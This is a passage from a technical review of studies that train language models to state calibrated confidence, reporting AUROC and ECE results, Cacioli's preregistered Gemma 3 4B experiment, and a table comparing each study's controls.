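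Even the rise from 0.51 to 0.59 in the smaller Llama model was uneven. The largest change was on TruthfulQA, where training raised the AUROC of stated confidence from a strongly inverted 0.301 to 0.454, which is still below chance. The teacher's AUROC was 0.818. On MMLU, AUROC fell from 0.601 to 0.549. The model contained the information, but this training transferred only a little of it to the stated confidence.

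Replacing the teacher with agreement among ten samples made calibration much worse, raising the ECE to 0.432. Hedna and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in the agreement score. But they report elsewhere that the score had an ECE of only 0.093 and an AUROC of 0.728 on this stream, so the problem may lie in how training used the score.

When the order of the subjects was reversed, ECE still fell in every model, but by 16 to 60% instead of 56 to 78%.

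### A preregistered failure

Before collecting any results for *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) registered a training plan and a rule for when to stop. The model, Gemma 3 4B, stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of its answers. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and converted the number of correct answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, paired with that target.

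Under the plan, the training set included only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model errors. As a result, almost all the confidence targets were near 95%. On 1,000 new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, which met the rule for stopping.

Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, in an exploratory test outside the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, although accuracy still fell to 49.7%. When Cacioli shuffled the targets between questions and repeated the training, AUROC was 0.501, so the gain depended on the targets, not on practice with the format.

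The retrained model's confidence was almost always 5% or 95%. Answers given 5% confidence were right 22.3% of the time, and those given 95% were right 77.1% of the time. Cacioli did not compute ECE, but these figures imply a value of about 0.18. Recalibration could move the two levels to 22% and 77%, but many answers would still share the same confidence.

There is good evidence that the model already had this information. Before training, a probe on its middle layer had an AUROC of 0.837 and one on its last layer had 0.805, both higher than the AUROC of the model's stated confidence after training. Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples and describes the training as compressing that signal. But that score is based on the number of correct answers, so it requires the answer key, which ordinary self-consistency does not.

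Results on MMLU are harder to interpret. AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, and accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%. Trivia training is unlikely to have taught the model enough to raise accuracy that much. The versions wrote their answers in different formats, which Cacioli read with different parsers. Only 66 of the shuffled version's 498 answers were readable, so it is a weak control here.

### Controls that separate the explanations

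The table lists each study's main evidence for distinguishing the explanations. "Held signal" means a comparison between the new confidence and another signal in a model without the confidence training.

| Study | Preference- or instruction-tuned at the start | AUROC | Held signal | Other control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | yes | not reported | no | penalty removed |
| Jin and colleagues | yes | not in main results | no | parts of the method removed |
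| Damani and colleagues | no | reported | token probability, probe | separate classifier |
| *CALIBER* | not stated | reported | no | swapped targets |
| Luo and colleagues | no | not in main results | no | questions with the same outcome |
| Hedna and colleagues | yes | reported | P(True) | different teacher |
| Cacioli | yes | reported | probes, token entropy | shuffled targets |

None of these studies compares the AUROC of a tuned model, its base model and its retrained version on the same answers, so they can't establish that a gain from retraining restored something that tuning took away. Part of a gain may also come from the retrained model giving different answers. In Cacioli's experiment, the retrained model made more mistakes, and some of them may have been easier to spot.

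Tests on unrelated subjects can narrow the possibilities further. Mathematics problems contain no information about a model's reliability on trivia, so training on them could not restore that information if tuning had erased it. If the model's confidence ranks its trivia answers better after mathematics training, the improvement must come from information still in the weights or from signs of difficulty that the two subjects share. Tuning may have obscured some of that information with noise, and retraining may have removed the noise.
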